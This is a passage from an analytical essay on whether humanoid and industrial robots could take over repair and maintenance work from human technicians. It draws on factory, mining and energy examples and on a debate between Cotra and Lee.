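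If robots could do these repairs at human speed, a ruler wouldn't need the mechanics. With 72 hours between breakdowns, one robot in nine would be repairing the others, and 144 extra robots would be enough to keep the group running. But if robots broke down every six hours and each repair took eight hours, they could never keep up with repairs, however many the ruler bought.

### Factories with few people

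Fanuc, a Japanese company, comes closest to having robots build robots. Its industrial robots have made parts for more robots near Mount Fuji since 2001, and can run unsupervised for up to 30 days. Fanuc still employs roughly 10,000 people worldwide to design, finish, sell and service its products.

Chinese newspapers call plants like this "dark factories" because machines don't need lights. Xiaomi opened one in Beijing in 2024 that it says can make 10 million phones a year. In 2015, Changying Precision, a maker of phone parts in Dongguan, reportedly cut the staff of one plant from 650 to 60. Chinese media said that monthly output per person rose from about 8,000 parts to 21,000. Those figures would mean that the plant's total output fell from 5.2 million parts a month to less than 1.3 million. Either the plant was making far less or the published numbers don't cover the same group of workers,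 so they don't show that 60 people did the work of 650.

The people who remain in highly automated plants do the jobs that vary most:

- Technicians clear jams, replace worn parts and restart machines after a fault.
- Engineers and programmers set up the machines for each new product.
- Inspectors deal with the faults that cameras and sensors miss or can't classify.
- Assemblers thread cables and fit soft or awkward parts.
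- Outside specialists service machines that the staff can't repair.

TSMC's chip factories fit the same pattern.

Humanoid makers plan to use their own machines too. Tesla began making Optimus in October 2026 at a plant in Fremont, California, but Infobae's *Tesla inició la producción de su robot Optimus* (2026) reports that the first ones will go to a training programme before they do productive work in Tesla's factories. Figure and another American maker, Apptronik, have also said that their robots will help to make more robots, but neither has published the share of the work that robots do. Alex Gajewski, who co-founded the Californian robotics lab Pantograph, predicts that in less than two years a robot will be able to assemble others of its kind. Other factories would still make the motors, gears and chips.

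### Data centres, solar farms, power lines and mines

Robots have advanced furthest in support work where the task is narrow or the site is closed to the public. In 2018 the Chinese company Alibaba demonstrated a data-centre robot that could find a failed hard disk and replace it in about four minutes. Disks are among the easiest parts to change because they slide into standard slots. Tracing a fault through the cables and cooling pipes of an AI server is much harder.

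AES, an American power company, estimated in 2024 that its Maximo robot could install solar panels in half the usual time at half the cost. In Australia, a robot from the Chinese firm Leapting placed nearly 10,000 panels at a 350 MW solar farm. If each panel produces 600 watts, the farm has about 580,000 panels, so the robot placed fewer than one in fifty. With a machine that only lifts panels, crews still have to drive piles, lay cables and connect the panels to the grid.

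People still mostly control the machines that work on power lines. West Japan Railway began using a large two-armed robot in 2024 to maintain the wires above its tracks. It stands on a crane truck, and an operator in the cab sees through its cameras and moves its arms. The company expected to need about 30 percent fewer workers for these jobs. At a Beijing trade fair in August 2026, a Tien Kung 3.0 humanoid demonstrated an inspection of power equipment, which is easier than a repair, especially one in a storm.

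Mining has the longest record. Rio Tinto has run driverless lorries at its iron ore mines in Western Australia since 2008, with controllers in Perth, about 1,500 kilometres away. It estimated that each lorry worked about 700 hours more in 2017 than one with a driver, and that loading and hauling cost about 15 percent less. The mines still need thousands of people, including the mechanics who maintain the lorries, and those mechanics have at least as much leverage as they did before the drivers were removed.

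### Whether hands or intelligence are the main limit

A Tesla engineer told investors that the hand was one of the hardest parts of Optimus to design, along with custom gears that might not be reliable. Musk agreed. Fingers have to be soft enough to handle delicate objects but tough enough to survive constant wear, and they can't heal the way skin does.

Rodney Brooks, a robotics pioneer and former MIT professor, thinks robots face a more basic problem than wear. According to Clara Collier's summary of his argument in the Cotra and Lee debate, which she moderated, human touch is so sophisticated that engineers have no sensors that can record the signals guiding a person's hand. They therefore lack suitable data for training robots. Video of people working won't supply that data, because it shows where the fingers went but not what they felt. Brooks points to an experiment in which a person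 with numbed fingertips took about four times as long to light a match, although her eyes, muscles and intelligence were unaffected.

Ludovic Righetti, who runs a robotics lab at New York University, agrees that robot hands are less sensitive than human ones. Some can be extremely dexterous, he says, but they can't find a single grain of sand by touch as a person can. Figure says the Figure 03's hands have touch sensors and cameras in the palms (Zino, 2026, *BMW Expands Factory Use of Humanoid Robots*). These may help with the training data, but nobody outside the company has published a comparison with a human hand.

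Cotra replies that today's humanoids are limited more by their software than by their hardware, as she thinks driverless cars were. Another reply to Brooks, which Collier mentioned, is that driverless cars make up for having cameras worse than human eyes by adding radar and lidar (which measures distance with lasers), so a robot might combine a crude pressure sensor with infrared. Binder argues that amputees farm and weld with a split hook, which has two rigid fingers and no sense of touch. He adds that a robot doesn't need to hold a tool designed for fingers if engineers can mount the tool on its arm.

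A person with a hook for a hand, however, has a lifetime of experience and usually another hand. Binder's point about tools is stronger for a new factory than for repairs, because a mechanic has to work on equipment that already exists. Lee partly agrees with Binder, and thinks cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could still do most tasks if people redesigned machines with bigger knobs.

One way to test who is right is to have a skilled mechanic try to repair a drone by operating a humanoid from another room. If the mechanic succeeded, the robot's body would be good enough and the remaining problem would be software. If the mechanic failed, better AI alone probably wouldn't be enough. The railway robot passes this test for some heavy jobs, but replacing a loose connector in a drone would be a much better test of Brooks's argument.

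### Unfamiliar faults

Robots learn fastest in simulation, where software can repeat a movement thousands of times in seconds. One result is a robot that performs a practised routine perfectly but fails when it meets an obstacle such as a kerb or a small child. Jim Fan, Nvidia's director of robotics, calls this the "blind gymnast" problem.

Broken machines often present unfamiliar situations. *Разработчики Xiaomi отправили парочку испытуемых на реальный завод*, a column by Леви in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, reports Xiaomi's claim that its robots' success rate in non-standard situations rose from almost 37 percent to just over 63 percent. If a repair had five unfamiliar steps and the robot succeeded at each one 63 percent of the time, it would finish about 10 percent of repairs without help. At 90 percent per step it would finish 59 percent, and at 99 percent about 95 percent.

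Companies are trying to close this gap by giving robots more practice. AgiBot runs a 3,000-square-metre "data factory" where people control robots through everyday tasks, and Tesla plans to have 10,000 to 20,000 robots practise in its "Optimus Academy". During a strike, a ruler could similarly have a few loyal experts guide many robots through difficult repairs from a safe place, but he would depend on those experts and on the network connecting them to the robots.

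### Thousands of parts that few people make

Musk says that Optimus has about 10,000 parts and that the slowest supplier will determine how many robots Tesla can make (易, 2026, *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了*). If machines could make 99 percent of those parts without people, people would still have to make about 100, and a strike at any supplier of those 100 could stop production once stocks ran out.

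Companies have little reason to automate production of the rarest parts. If automating a step costs $200,000 in engineering and saves $1 per part, a factory that makes a million parts a year recovers the money in about ten weeks. One that makes 500 a year would need 400 years, so it keeps its workers. If a general-purpose robot could learn the step for $2,000, the smaller factory would recover its money in four years. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to solve this problem, but her argument depends on robots that learn cheaply, which no maker has yet demonstrated across many trades.

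Carmakers are not rushing to replace their specialised machines either. Renault has 11,000 conventional industrial robots and plans to have ten humanoids at work by the end of 2026 and 350 a year later. In Carscoops' *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster* (2026), Ben Armstrong of MIT says a humanoid can be a "million-dollar solution to a one-hundred-dollar problem". General Motors is testing robots with arms and hands but no legs, the simpler kind that Lee expects companies to choose.

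### The signs Cotra and Lee are watching

Cotra and Lee named similar signs that would change their minds over the next two or three years.

| Sign | Where it stands in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Better hands | Makers have added touch sensors, but Tesla still calls the hand a main obstacle |
| More humanoids | Shipments grew almost fourfold in a year, mostly for shows, research and data |
| Lower cost | Unitree's average price fell 72 percent in two years |
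| Easier repair | Makers publish success rates but rarely hours between breakdowns or repair times |
| Machines doing more of the work behind chips and power | Robots do single tasks, and people still do most of the repairs |

Lee would take a rapid rise in the number of humanoids as a sign that he was wrong, even if the robots were "not amazing". That rise has begun. Smart Analytics Global counted 5,100 humanoids in the first half of 2025 and 19,100 in the first half of 2026, a doubling about every six months. Counterpoint expects more than 50,000 in all of 2026. If yearly production then doubled every year, it would reach 100 million in 2037, roughly consistent with Lee's guess of 10 to 20 years from a working prototype to 100 million robots or more.

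Forecasters expect slower growth than that. IDC (2026), another market research firm, predicts just over 510,000 shipments in 2030, about ten times Counterpoint's figure for 2026. Musk wants Tesla alone to make 20,000 robots a week and says reaching that rate will take at least a year. One week at that rate would supply the hypothetical fleet 17 times over. Tesla has not disclosed how many it makes now.

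Sales to factories should count as stronger evidence than sales to dance troupes, and repeat orders from factories would be stronger still, because a customer who buys again has seen what the repairs cost. Wang Xingxing, Unitree's founder, recently shortened his forecast for a breakthrough in physical AI from up to ten years to one to three, according to udn's *上市後首份季報 宇樹科技第3季淨利潤年降17.3%*. His company sells the robots, so BMW's next order would be better evidence than his forecast.

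TSMC and the power industry publish staff totals, which are a start towards the count of human and machine tasks that Cotra wants. But these totals don't separate technicians who watch an automated line from those who rebuild its pumps by hand. A yearly count of repair hours by task would show whether robots were replacing the technicians who do repairs as well as those who watch the line.
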